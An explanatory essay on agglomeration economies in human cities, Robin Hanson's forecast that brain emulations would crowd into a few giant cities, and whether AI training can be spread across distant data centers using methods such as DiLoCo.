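# Agglomeration economies, Robin Hanson's em cities and the clustering of AI compute and talent

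## Why are people and firms more productive when they are close together?

Agglomeration economies are the productivity gains that people and firms get from being near many others. Economists developed the idea to explain cities. The economist Robin Hanson later used it to predict how brain emulations (computer models of particular human brains) would live if anyone could build them, and people now use similar reasoning to discuss where AI data centers and researchers gather.

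Agglomeration economies are productivity gains that come from having other firms and people nearby. This makes them external to the firm. A car maker that lowers its cost per car by doubling the size of its plant gets an internal economy of scale, which it would get even with no other firms around. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) models a firm's output per worker as y = G(N) × f(k), where k is capital per worker and N is the city's population. The firm chooses k but not N. If G rises with N, the same worker with the same machines produces more in a bigger city, and that increase is the agglomeration economy.

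A natural advantage is a benefit of the place itself, such as a harbor or cheap power, that does not depend on who else is there. Manhattan's port drew people in the nineteenth century and would have drawn some of them even if the island had been empty. In his *Introduction* to a volume on agglomeration, Glaeser (2010) cites statistical work in which observable natural advantages explain only about a quarter of industrial concentration. Agglomeration need not explain all the rest, since some natural advantages go unmeasured, but it is hard to think of one that would lead banks to crowd into a few blocks of Manhattan.

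### Suppliers, workers and ideas

Economists still start from the list that Alfred Marshall drew up in 1890. Firms in a cluster can use the same specialized suppliers, hire from a deep labor market, and benefit from knowledge spillovers, which occur when useful knowledge passes to others nearby without anyone fully paying for it. *Unravelling urban advantages* (Donovan, de Graaff and colleagues, 2021) quotes Marshall's remark that in such a cluster "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries".

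Marshall listed what a firm finds nearby, while Duranton and Puga (2020), in *The Economics of Urban Density*, use a newer grouping based on how the firm benefits, through sharing, matching and learning. Hollywood, an example from Duranton and Kerr (2015), in *The Logic of Agglomeration*, illustrates the first two. The studios share law firms that work only on entertainment, which a few studios could not keep busy. Matching happens when a casting director finds an actor who suits a particular part. For learning, Glaeser cites a study of American hospitals by Katherine Baicker and Amitabh Chandra. They found that hospitals with better neighbors tended to improve their use of cheap procedures that clearly help patients but that many hospitals neglect. Doctors may well have learned from colleagues across town, although neighboring hospitals also have other things in common.

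A deep labor market works through both matching and sharing. Workers can find the employer who most needs their skills, and when one firm shrinks while another grows, people can change jobs without moving house. Henry Overman and Diego Puga tested the second effect on British industries. They found more clustering in industries whose plants grow and shrink independently of one another, as expected if workers and firms benefit when one plant is hiring while another is laying off. Glaeser cautions that causation could run the other way, because clustering may itself make it easier for plants to hire and fire.

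Jane Jacobs, writing about American cities in 1961, emphasized unplanned contact between people in different lines of work. If firms gain mainly from others in their own industry, as Marshall argued, a town devoted to one trade is enough, but if they gain from variety, as Jacobs argued, they need a large and mixed city. Both patterns exist. Glaeser summarizes work by Jed Kolko showing that service industries are less clustered than manufacturing industries but more urban. Which kind of gain is larger remains unsettled. Earlier reviews suggested that the answer depends strongly on context. *Which Agglomeration Externalities Matter Most And Why?* then examined the question by pooling 73 articles, and Duranton and Puga say that how to separate the two effects is largely an open empirical question.

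### Why cheap communication did not empty the cities

Glaeser reduces all of these gains to savings on transport, broadly defined as moving goods, people and ideas, because a nearby firm differs from a distant one only in being easier to reach. On this view, cities should have declined as freight, travel and telephone calls became cheap. Shipping goods did become a weaker reason to cluster. Chicago and New York grew around ports and rail yards, but few modern clusters depend on shipping goods. Moving people stayed expensive, though, because travel takes time and productive people's time is worth more every decade.

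Glaeser bases his account of ideas on a model he built with Giacomo Ponzetto, in which one sector invents, one manufactures and one works the land. The inventors gain most from being in a city and need the least land, so they stay. When communication and transport improve, manufacturers can leave for cheaper places, where they produce more. Each new idea is then worth more because it can be applied to more production, so the city's inventing sector grows. Cheap communication therefore hurts a manufacturing city like Detroit but helps a city like New York that produces ideas.

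The model fits the record of the past half century, but it assumes that ideas pass best within cities, so we can't use it to predict whether they always will. The direct evidence is mixed. French surveys reviewed by Duranton and Puga show that firms in dense places communicate more with each other, and that this communication is associated with higher wages, but they show little sign that density increases face-to-face contact. A study by Sitian Liu and Yichen Su, reported in City Journal, found that remote work has reduced the extra pay of city workers since the pandemic. In *How Close Is Close?*, Rosenthal and Strange (2019) suggest that calls and messages often complement meetings, as when partners who first met in person go on to work at a distance. They also note that nobody had carefully studied whether cheaper communication changes the distance over which agglomeration has effects.

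### How large the gains are

Economists express the gain as an elasticity, the percentage change in productivity that goes with a one percent change in city size or density. If the elasticity δ is the same at every size, productivity is y = cN^δ, where N is city size or density and c is a constant. Doubling N then multiplies productivity by 2^δ, a gain of about 3.5 percent if the elasticity is 0.05 and about 7 percent if it is 0.10. At 0.05, a tenfold increase in N raises productivity by about 12 percent.

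Duranton and Puga take 0.04 as the consensus elasticity for density. Simple comparisons of pay across cities give slightly higher elasticities. Puga (2024) reports 0.051 for earnings in Peru, and Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias find 0.057 for average wages in American metropolitan areas in 2020, or 4.0 percent per doubling.

The largest recent review, *Unraveling urban advantages* (Donovan, Graaff and colleagues, 2024), puts the likely range lower, at 0.015 to 0.039, or 1.0 to 2.7 percent per doubling. It combines 6,684 estimates from 294 studies in 54 countries. It finds that publication bias pushes estimates in the literature upward, and that studies with more detailed data, which can control for more, report smaller effects. Their 2021 working paper gave 0.027 to 0.064 from the same number of estimates, so the result is sensitive to how one combines the studies. Still, the publication bias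 is a reason to treat 0.04 as nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

Elasticities for size and for density are also not interchangeable. Duranton and Puga measure density by counting the people within ten kilometers of the average resident. By this measure, an American metropolitan area with twice the population is only about 42 percent denser. The United States has ten times as many people per square kilometer as Canada, but Canada is denser by Duranton and Puga's measure, with 343,000 people within ten kilometers of the average resident compared with 306,000 in the United States.

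### Separating the gains from sorting

Productive places attract people, so when larger cities are more productive, their size may be the result and not the cause. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by predicting present density from old population figures or from the soil, which should have little to do with what makes an office productive today. Others have looked for chance differences between places. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti compared existing plants in American counties that had won a large new plant with those in the counties that had come second. Duranton and Puga conclude from this research that density does cause higher productivity.

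Sorting, the tendency of more productive people and firms to choose larger cities, is harder to correct for. *Cities and Skills* (Glaeser and Maré, 2000) found that American workers in cities earned 33 percent more than those outside them, but some of them would have earned more anywhere. Researchers usually correct for this by following the same people as they move, which removes the effect of talent, upbringing and anything else about them that stays fixed. In French data, this cuts the estimated effect of density on wages by about a third.

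Census records from before 1980 do not follow individuals, so Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens (2023), in *The Urban Wage Premium in Historical Perspective*, needed another way. They start from the fact that people choose places for their amenities. The same amenities attract people with certain visible traits, such as schooling or age, and people with certain invisible ones, such as drive. The average visible traits of a city's residents therefore carry information about the invisible traits too, and the researchers can control for them. The method works only if the visible traits are varied enough to reflect every amenity that matters. Applied to American men aged 25 to 65, it gives these figures:

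| Year | Raw urban wage gap (%) | Premium after correction for sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 31.6 | 13.2 |
| 1950 | 21.9 | 16.2 |
| 1960 | 23.6 | 13.4 |
| 1970 | 23.6 | 9.2 |
| 1980 | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| 1990 | 25.6 | about 5 |
| 2000 | 31.4 | about 5 |
| 2010 | 30.1 | about 5 |

The raw gap was nearly as wide in 2010 as in 1940, but the part that cities themselves seem to cause fell from 16.2 percent in 1950 to about 5 percent in 2010. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures of about 12 percent for 1940 and 1950 and "a few percent" for 2010.) From 1980 on, the results agree with studies that did follow individuals, which is good support for the method, but the results for earlier decades have no such check. College graduates gained more than others, generally by three to five percentage points. An elasticity of 0.02 would also produce a premium of about 5 percent between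 two places that differ tenfold in size, so the wage history is roughly consistent with the lower elasticity estimates.

Jorge De la Roca and Diego Puga tracked where workers had gained their experience and found that about half the benefit of a dense city comes immediately. The other half builds up over years of work there and stays with people who leave, which looks like learning. Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman (2025), in *There's Nothing in the Air*, dispute that reading with French administrative data. Wages do grow faster in larger cities, but 80 percent of the difference disappears after controlling for workers' firms and coworkers. Among workers who stay in the same job, the difference shrinks by 94.1 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

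This is strong evidence against the idea that knowledge spreads freely through a city, but weaker evidence against the idea that cities make people more productive. Workers in larger cities change jobs more often and so move up faster to better-paying employers, which is a gain from matching. Controlling for coworkers may also remove some real learning, since most of us learn from our coworkers.

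### How quickly the gains fade with distance

The gains from being close shrink within a short distance, as they should if ideas pass between people who meet. Rosenthal and Strange collect the evidence. Jobs five to ten miles away encourage new businesses about half as much as jobs within five miles. Within New York City, jobs less than a mile away have about twice the effect of those one to five miles away. Advertising agencies in Manhattan benefit from other agencies up to roughly 750 meters off. In Berlin, where building the Wall cut access to whole districts and its fall restored it, the estimated spillovers reach about zero at ten minutes' travel, which is half a mile on foot or two and a half miles by subway.

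Some of these effects are mostly confined to a single building. When a large firm anchors an office building, the other tenants employ 15 to 18 percent more people in that firm's industry, while tenants of the next building on the same side of the street employ one percent more. Within tall buildings, firms have more workers per square foot when others in their industry are on the same floor. This effect mostly disappears three floors away, which is about as far as people will take the stairs.

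Some benefits of clustering extend farther than others. Trucks can carry parts across a state, and a labor market extends about as far as people will commute. American industries that depend more on shared suppliers tend to be more clustered at the state level, while more innovative industries tend to be more clustered only at the zip code level. Rosenthal and Strange take this short range as a sign of knowledge spillovers. The inference is sensible but indirect, because most of these studies observe where firms are, not what their employees tell one another.

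### What limits the size of a city

The drawbacks of crowding grow with a city's size. Duranton and Kerr weigh them against the benefits using two curves: w(N), the wage that a city of N people can support, and H(N), the cost of living there (rent, travel, congestion and pollution). The difference, w(N) − H(N), grows at first, peaks and then declines. People keep arriving as long as they do better there than elsewhere, so the city tends to settle at a size beyond the peak.

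Duranton and Puga are less sure that cities end up too dense. A newcomer ignores the traffic she adds for others, which tends to make cities too dense, but she also ignores any increase in her neighbors' productivity, which tends to leave cities not dense enough. Local building restrictions also reduce density.

Housing takes about 16 percent of income in a French city of 100,000 and 39 percent in one the size of Paris. Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and Laurent Gobillon used these shares and the rise of house prices with density to derive an elasticity of living costs with respect to density of 0.03 in smaller cities and 0.08 in those above ten million people. With a productivity elasticity of 0.04, extra density raises productivity more than living costs in the smaller cities, but less in the very large ones. This calculation omits the non-monetary effects of big cities, including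 their pleasures, crime and disease. Early in the nineteenth century, young people in the countryside could expect to live eight to twelve years longer than those in towns.

Nobody has established the best size for a city. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) compares incomes and rents across 102 Australian urban areas. Rents rose faster with city size than incomes in 93.2 percent of the resampled estimates, but the interval still includes the opposite result, so the data do not identify a best size. Duranton and Puga think that a city somewhat too large or too small loses little. They expect losses to grow faster beyond that range, especially where a city cannot spread outward. French house prices rise about twice as fast when a city grows only by becoming denser. Because the gains and costs of city growth are so close in size, even a modest fall in the cost of crowding could make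 the best size much larger.

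## Why did Robin Hanson expect brain emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, and do the objections hold?

Robin Hanson's forecast depends on the drawbacks of crowding becoming much smaller. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) supposes that engineers can make brain emulations, or ems, good enough to behave as the original people would. Anyone with spare hardware can copy an em like a file or run it at a different speed. Once renting that hardware costs much less than supporting a human worker, ems take over nearly all jobs. Hanson predicts that most ems will live in a few hot, dense cities, or perhaps in only one.

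He also assumes that cheap emulation arrives before any other kind of human-level AI. From the rate of progress he saw, he guessed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared. AI has since come very far, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so his order of events now looks unlikely. The city forecast is therefore only about how minds like ours would arrange themselves if they ran on computers and did most of the world's work.

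### From virtual meetings to giant cities

Hanson begins with the tradeoff between the benefits and drawbacks of larger cities. By his figures, a city with twice the population produces 10 percent more per person and 21 percent more patents, and needs 11 percent less road and 9 percent less electrical cable per person. It also has 12 percent more crime, 17 percent more AIDS cases and 34 percent more traffic congestion costs per person. Of these drawbacks, congestion grows fastest, so a society that got rid of it could have much larger cities.

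Hanson takes history as evidence that such a change can move a lot of people. In the farming era, when crime, disease and transport made large towns hard to sustain, only about 75 percent as many people lived in towns of a given size as in towns half as large. Town size doubles about ten times between a thousand people and a million, so at that ratio fewer than six people would live in cities of a million for every hundred in towns of a thousand. In rich countries today the ratio is close to 100 percent, so each size class holds about the same number of people. Hanson gives no ratio for ems, but a rise to 133 percent would put about eighteen people in cities of a million for each one in towns of a thousand.

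Ems could bring about such a rise because most of them do office work and meet in virtual reality. Only signals travel between their brains, so a meeting across town adds no traffic. Hanson thinks secure computers might also reduce crime and disease. If the gains from being close stay the same while the main drawback of crowding nearly disappears, the largest cities outgrow the rest. Most ems would then live in a handful of cities, so only a handful of nations would matter.

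Hanson has in mind cities of about a trillion residents. His *A City Is A Village Of Villages* notes that typical communities grew from about thirty people among foragers to a thousand among farmers and a million in industrial society, each roughly the square of the one before. The next square is a trillion. He says he had already reached a similar figure by considering how little space ems need and how little they travel. In the book, however, he calls extrapolations of this kind "clearly fantastic predictions" from a few data points. They show the scale of change he thinks possible but can't support much more.

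### Why distance would still matter

If ems can meet without traveling, it isn't obvious why they need a city at all. Hanson's answer is signal delay, the time a message takes to travel between two places, which can never be less than light would need. Humans take about a tenth of a second to react, so two people in virtual reality won't notice how far apart they are if a signal can go there and back within that time. An em that thinks k times as fast as a human also reacts k times as fast. The greatest distance for a natural meeting is then

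d = (speed of light × 0.1 second) ÷ (2 × k).

The table gives this distance for four speeds. The last column replaces the tenth of a second with two seconds as the em experiences them. Keith Henson proposed that limit for something like a telephone call, and Hanson discusses it in *Henson On Ems*.

| Speed relative to a human | Distance for a natural meeting | Distance for a slow phone call |
|---|---|---|
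| 1 | 15,000 km | anywhere on Earth |
| 16 | 940 km | 19,000 km |
| 1,000 (a kilo-em) | 15 km | 300 km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 300 m |

Ems at human speed could therefore live almost anywhere and still meet. At 16 times human speed, two ems could meet with one in Paris and the other in Berlin. The distance shrinks to the size of a city only at around a thousand times human speed, so the pull to cluster depends on how fast ems run and how much delay they will tolerate. In an interview, Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, Hanson gave a distance of about 40 km for a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed. A kilo-em content with slow phone calls could live 300 km from its colleagues.

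Hanson's chapter *Scales* argues that the cost of running an em should be nearly proportional to its speed, perhaps up to a million times human speed, because much of a brain's work happens in parallel. An hour of thought would then cost about the same whether the em runs fast or slowly, but running fast has advantages. Fast managers can coordinate more people. Fast workers can also avoid having their skills go out of date. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, and a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, can fit a hundred-year career into about 37 days. Above that speed, however, an em would notice delays when talking to most of its city. The chapter *Variations* adds that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities grow wider.

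The city forecast therefore depends on the growth forecast, one of the most disputed parts of the book. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Hanson's Predictions*, expects ems to add a few percentage points to annual growth and finds monthly doubling implausible. If the economy doubled every ten years, an em running at only ten times human speed could finish a hundred-year career within one doubling and meet naturally with anyone within 1,500 km. Managers might still want to run faster, but ordinary workers would have much less reason to, and so less reason to live in a dense city.

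### How to cool a city of computers

A trillion fast minds would give off a great deal of heat. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expects computers after about 2035 to use reversible designs, which waste less energy per operation when they run more slowly. Suppose that N processors run at speed s. They do N × s units of computing. The hardware costs pN, where p is the price of a processor. Energy and cooling cost qNs², because the energy wasted per operation rises with speed and so does the number of operations per second. Dividing the total cost by the amount of computing gives

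cost per unit of computing = p/s + qs.

Running faster spreads the price of the hardware over more work but raises the energy bill. The cost is lowest when s = √(p/q). At that speed, half the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. Hanson then guesses that about half of a city's volume would be pipes. This step is looser because equal spending need not mean equal space, but he argues that pipes and the room to hold them are the main expense of cooling.

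Hanson concludes that cooling does not limit the size of cities. The heat a city produces grows with its volume, while the surface through which coolant enters and leaves grows more slowly. He proposes a branching network of pipes, like blood vessels, that brings coolant close to every point. The share of volume given to pipes then grows with the logarithm of the city's volume, so each doubling of volume adds the same amount to that share. Economists often model a city's output as the activity inside it raised to a power slightly above one, and any such power eventually outgrows a logarithm.

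A reader of Hanson's *City Travel Scaling* objected that if each doubling in size gives pipes a further fixed share of the city's volume, they eventually fill it. The answer in the comments was that engineers can also change other things, such as the pressure in the pipes, so that the total cost grows logarithmically while the pipes leave room for computers. That repairs the argument in principle, but small gains from size make it less robust than Hanson suggests. Suppose pipes fill half the city and each doubling takes another one percent of its volume. The space for computers then shrinks by 2 percent, which a productivity gain of 2.8 percent per doubling (an elasticity of 0.04) more than offsets. Once pipes fill 70 percent of the city, the next doubling takes 3.3 percent of the remaining space and is no longer worthwhile. At Hanson's gain of 10 percent per doubling, growth would remain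 worthwhile until pipes filled almost nine tenths of the volume.

Branching pipes also solve the problem only inside the city, because the heat still has to go somewhere outside it. Henson guessed that an em at a million times human speed would draw 20 kilowatts, which scales down to 20 watts for a kilo-em. A trillion kilo-ems would then use 20 terawatts, about as much power as all of humanity uses now. Removing that heat with water that enters near freezing and leaves near boiling would take roughly 48,000 cubic meters a second, nearly three times the flow of the Mississippi. Hanson acknowledges that his argument needs big reservoirs of cool air or water nearby, but most places would not have enough for a city of a trillion.

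In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson puts computers running office workers in the center and most mining, manufacturing and other physical work outside it, with air cooling at the edge, water cooling farther in and perhaps molten salt at the core. According to the chapter *Infrastructure*, high rents would push the center both upward and underground, and whole districts might lie under domes that keep out dust and damp. Heat, pressure and chemicals could make much of the city toxic to people. The ems would mostly see attractive virtual streets, but physical travel would feel very slow to them. A fifteen-minute drive across town would feel like more than ten days to a kilo-em.

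### Would virtual minds have any reason to live close together?

Caplan thinks the most profitable ems would be docile, "robot-like" workers and that this would make most of the book's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to test that claim on five random pages, including page 216, which contains the argument about cities. Caplan objected that telecommuting "hasn't done much on this front so far", and asked whether being virtual doesn't remove most of the social reasons to live near others.

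Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual reality would make telecommuting "a nearly perfect substitute for in-person meetings, at least at close distances". Fast ems would notice delays across a city. Perhaps 20 percent of ems would also do physical jobs, and every em would need hardware that someone has to house and maintain. As for the social reasons, Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems would keep mostly the same range of desires as humans, even desires that no longer serve a purpose. An em would still want friends, and delayed replies would make talking to them less enjoyable.

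Hanson's argument is stronger than Caplan's if ems are fast. Human telecommuters can work with people thousands of kilometers away without noticing a delay, so we can infer little from their experience about fast ems, which would notice one. Caplan's doubt is much stronger if ems are slow, because perfect virtual meetings would make it as easy to leave the city as to live in a larger one.

Hanson's own criticism of Henson's tiny communities raises a further difficulty. He said that the distance over which people can talk without delay has mattered little to the size of cities, and that how far they can commute in an hour has mattered more. If ems don't commute, it is unclear what would set the size of their cities. But history may be a poor guide here, because nobody has yet lived in a society where people notice a lag when they call across town. Before the telegraph, talking to someone usually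 meant traveling to them, and since the telephone, delay has hardly mattered anywhere on Earth. Hanson's remark is still a reason not to treat 15 km as the edge of an em city, since he expects important dealings to reach farther than easy conversation.

Caplan also asked why computer viruses couldn't plague ems as germs plague us. Hanson pointed to computer systems that engineers can prove secure, but it is optimistic to expect that of a whole civilization. For cities, a simpler answer is that computer viruses, unlike germs, don't need a crowd to spread easily. They can cross an ocean as easily as a street, so moving to the countryside would not protect an em that stayed connected. Theft and infection might be terrible problems for ems without being reasons to avoid cities.

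### Cheap power as a rival to company

Computing can also go where electricity and cooling are cheap. A reader raised this when Hanson first wrote about em cities, citing data centers near dams or in Iceland. Other readers suggested that ems might live entirely online or in a few data centers. Hanson replied that ems would still gain from physical interaction, and that "tightly clustered data centers are cities." The Avery Review reports that Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and attributes this to its nearness to Washington and to infrastructure left from earlier development.

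However, data centers might cluster because of a natural advantage, such as cheap power from a dam, and gain nothing from being near one another. Hanson's cost formula suggests that such an advantage could be large. At the best speed, a unit of computing costs 2√(pq), so halving the price of energy and cooling cuts the cost by 29 percent and lets each dollar buy 41 percent more computing. At an elasticity of 0.04, a city without the cheap power would have to be almost 6,000 times larger to compensate. Even at Hanson's 10 percent per doubling, it would have to be about twelve times larger.

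Cheap power could scatter ems because dams and cold rivers have limited capacity. Once the best site was full, new arrivals might do better at another one than by paying more to stay with the crowd. If one site had far more cheap power than any other, though, ems would crowd there even more. The objection about power seems stronger than Caplan's because it applies to ems of any speed.

### From ten million residents to a trillion

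In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute welcomed Hanson's use of social science but found some of the extrapolations strained. His example was Hanson's claim that the benefits of agglomeration would continue among ems, which the book supports by citing a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centers. Baum wrote that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but that this doesn't follow from the data centers being large.

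In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that economists understand in some detail what pushes activity together and apart. He expected travel congestion to fall greatly while most of the forces for concentration stayed strong, so he called clustering "a quite safe prediction". This argument is better than the Amazon article's, but it assumes the point that most needs defending, that the gains from clustering would stay strong among minds so unlike city dwellers and in cities so much larger than any that exist.

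If productivity rises 10 percent with each doubling of population, a city that grows from 10 million residents to a trillion (about 16.6 doublings) becomes about 4.9 times as productive. But 10 percent per doubling corresponds to an elasticity of nearly 0.14, far above economists' estimates for wages and productivity. An elasticity of 0.05 gives a factor of only about 1.8, and 0.02 gives about 1.26. All of these figures hold only if the relationship observed in cities of up to a few tens of millions of people continues unchanged at populations several powers of ten larger.

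The smaller figures weaken the forecast less than one might expect, because competition in Hanson's em economy drives wages down to near the cost of hardware, and a firm 26 percent more productive than its rivals would soon replace them. His forecast requires the gains from size to exceed the costs at every step of a city's growth. Gains of 10 percent per doubling could do so even if the costs of cooling, rents and delays were fairly high, but if the gains were only one or two percent, slightly higher costs than he expected would stop the cities from growing long before they reached a trillion ems.

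### Which gains would survive copying?

Human cities raise productivity through sharing, matching and learning, and copying would affect each differently. The benefits of sharing would survive best for physical things. Neighbors could use the same power lines, cooling mains and repair shops, and they would want suppliers close by because transport feels so slow to a kilo-em. Cities would matter less for sharing specialists, because an em firm anywhere could run a copy of the best lawyer in a rare field for an afternoon, while a human city needs many clients to keep such a lawyer busy.

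Matching workers to jobs would mostly stop depending on city size. In Hanson's world, most wages go to copies of about a thousand people, whose abilities everyone knows, and an employer with blank hardware can load the right copy from a distance. The copy may well have to run near its colleagues, but the employer doesn't need a large local labor market to find it.

Learning is harder to judge. Hanson assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to rearrange them, so ems can't merge their memories and would have to learn from one another by talking and watching, as people do. For fast ems, this favors being close together. Caplan doubted, however, that a population copied from so few people would produce many small innovations. Hanson responded, "I have no idea what he is thinking here." Caplan's doubt makes sense if ideas come from contact between people who think differently, as Jane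 Jacobs believed. Copies diverge as they gain experience, and Hanson expects teams to mix thinking styles, but a thousand original people is still very few for a city of a trillion ems. Hanson also expects innovation to matter less to em growth, which would come mainly from building more hardware and more workers, so a shortage of new ideas would hurt em cities less than ours.

Even if ems still learned more in dense cities, that might not keep them there. Human workers who leave a dense city seem to keep what they gained there through experience, but each can take it to only one new place. An em could learn its trade in the largest city and then send a million copies to wherever power was cheapest.

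## Does AI training need its chips in one place?

Like an em, a finished AI model can be copied to any data center with suitable chips. Training is harder to spread across data centers because many thousands of chips have to work on the same set of numbers. People often give this as the reason AI companies build such large sites.

In late November 2026, the research organization Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Together, their computing hardware can draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 with cooling and other overheads, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The five sites with the most power account for 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts. The table gives their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

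| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These are estimates. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, also from Epoch AI (2026), estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

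In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites in its database held 44 percent of the world's AI compute. It also found that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more with each watt. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the capacity record, at sites in different states. The sites are enormous, but they are hundreds of kilometers apart. In December 2025, the largest held less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

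### How synchronous training works

In synchronous training, all chips exchange and average their updates before any starts the next step. Suppose two sites share a training run. Both begin with the same copy of the model, and each takes half of a large batch of text. Each site computes a gradient, which is a list of small changes, one per parameter, that would improve the model's predictions on its half. The sites exchange these lists, average them and apply the average, so their copies are still identical when the next step begins.

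Distance lengthens each training step through signal delay and the time needed to send data over a link with limited bandwidth. Light in fiber takes about five microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes about 10 milliseconds. If the model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes, a site has to send 2 terabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits per second, or 160 times as long as the round trip. If the computing takes five seconds and the sites then wait for the exchange, limited bandwidth lengthens the step by about a third and signal delay by 0.2 percent. A kilo-em would find the same 10 milliseconds a tiresome pause in a conversation. A company can shorten the transfer time by laying more fiber, but the speed of light limits how far it can reduce signal delay.

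Some exchanges require chips to be very close. Several chips often share a single multiplication and have to combine their results before the next one. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes a model with 120 layers that needs 480 such exchanges per step, one after another. At nine microseconds each, they take about four milliseconds. If those chips were 1,000 km apart, signal delay alone would add up to at least 2.4 seconds. But the group that has to stay together can be small. Falcon-180B's developers trained it on 4,096 chips, arranged as 64 copies of the model with 64 chips each. The copies only had to exchange averaged updates, which can travel long distances.

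### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023 to reduce the traffic between sites. Each of M sites starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for H steps, which leaves site m with its own parameters, θₘ. The sites then exchange only their total changes and average them:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

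A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site continues training from the updated model. Traffic falls by a factor of H. With H = 100 in the example above, the 1.6-second transfer happens once every 500 seconds of computing instead of once every five.

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of synchronous training. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments went up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, but that the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a central run.

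The original method also sends all the parameters at once and makes every site wait for the slowest. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, deals with the first problem by sending the model in pieces while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) deals with the second by using a central program that collects each piece from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A group that breaks down can copy the current model from a healthy one and rejoin.

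Chip failures are a serious problem in very large runs even when all the chips are in one building. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds. In a simulation with that failure rate, a run split into eight groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could drop broken chips and carry on.

The researchers also trained real models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Average scores on text tests were within one point of conventional training at every size, and slightly higher at the two larger sizes. Scores on image tests were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at every size. The paper describes this as matching conventional training, which slightly overstates the image results. With fifty times more data, however, a 2-billion-parameter model went from slightly behind the conventional version to slightly ahead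 on both kinds of test.

For eight data centers training a 5-billion-parameter model, they calculated that conventional training needs links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. The new method needs 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if it compresses the updates. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States. It ran about as fast as a version in a single data center, while conventional training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower. They call this last comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a conventional run over such distances would arrange for more bandwidth. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind's website, gives the speedup as more than twenty times and leaves out the caveat.

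The comparison with a single data center is better evidence, since it shows that a few gigabits per second were enough for a widely scattered run to lose almost no speed. But 12 billion parameters is small next to the two trillion of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and the experiments can't show that quality would hold up at that size. Researchers are still working on the exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, for example, replaces part of the exact averaging with a looser mixing of the copies that tolerates delays and failures better.

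### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

A company that can afford enough fiber may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a synchronous training run that would use 10 gigawatts, about eight times the power of Colossus 2. The data centers would sit beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect them.

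The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second per step for exchanging updates, so that the run takes at most five days longer. Signal delay around the network takes up 24 milliseconds of that quarter-second. Sending the updates in the remaining time requires links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

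Such links would be affordable. The fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. Epoch AI concludes that the run is technically feasible and that a shortage of power at any one site is unlikely to stop AI from scaling. It still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find the power, and to combine sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

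This estimate depends heavily on the assumed batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. With batches of that size, each step of the same run would take about 0.27 seconds, and adding a 0.22-second exchange to each step would nearly double the training time. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but signal delay alone would still add about 9 percent to the training time.

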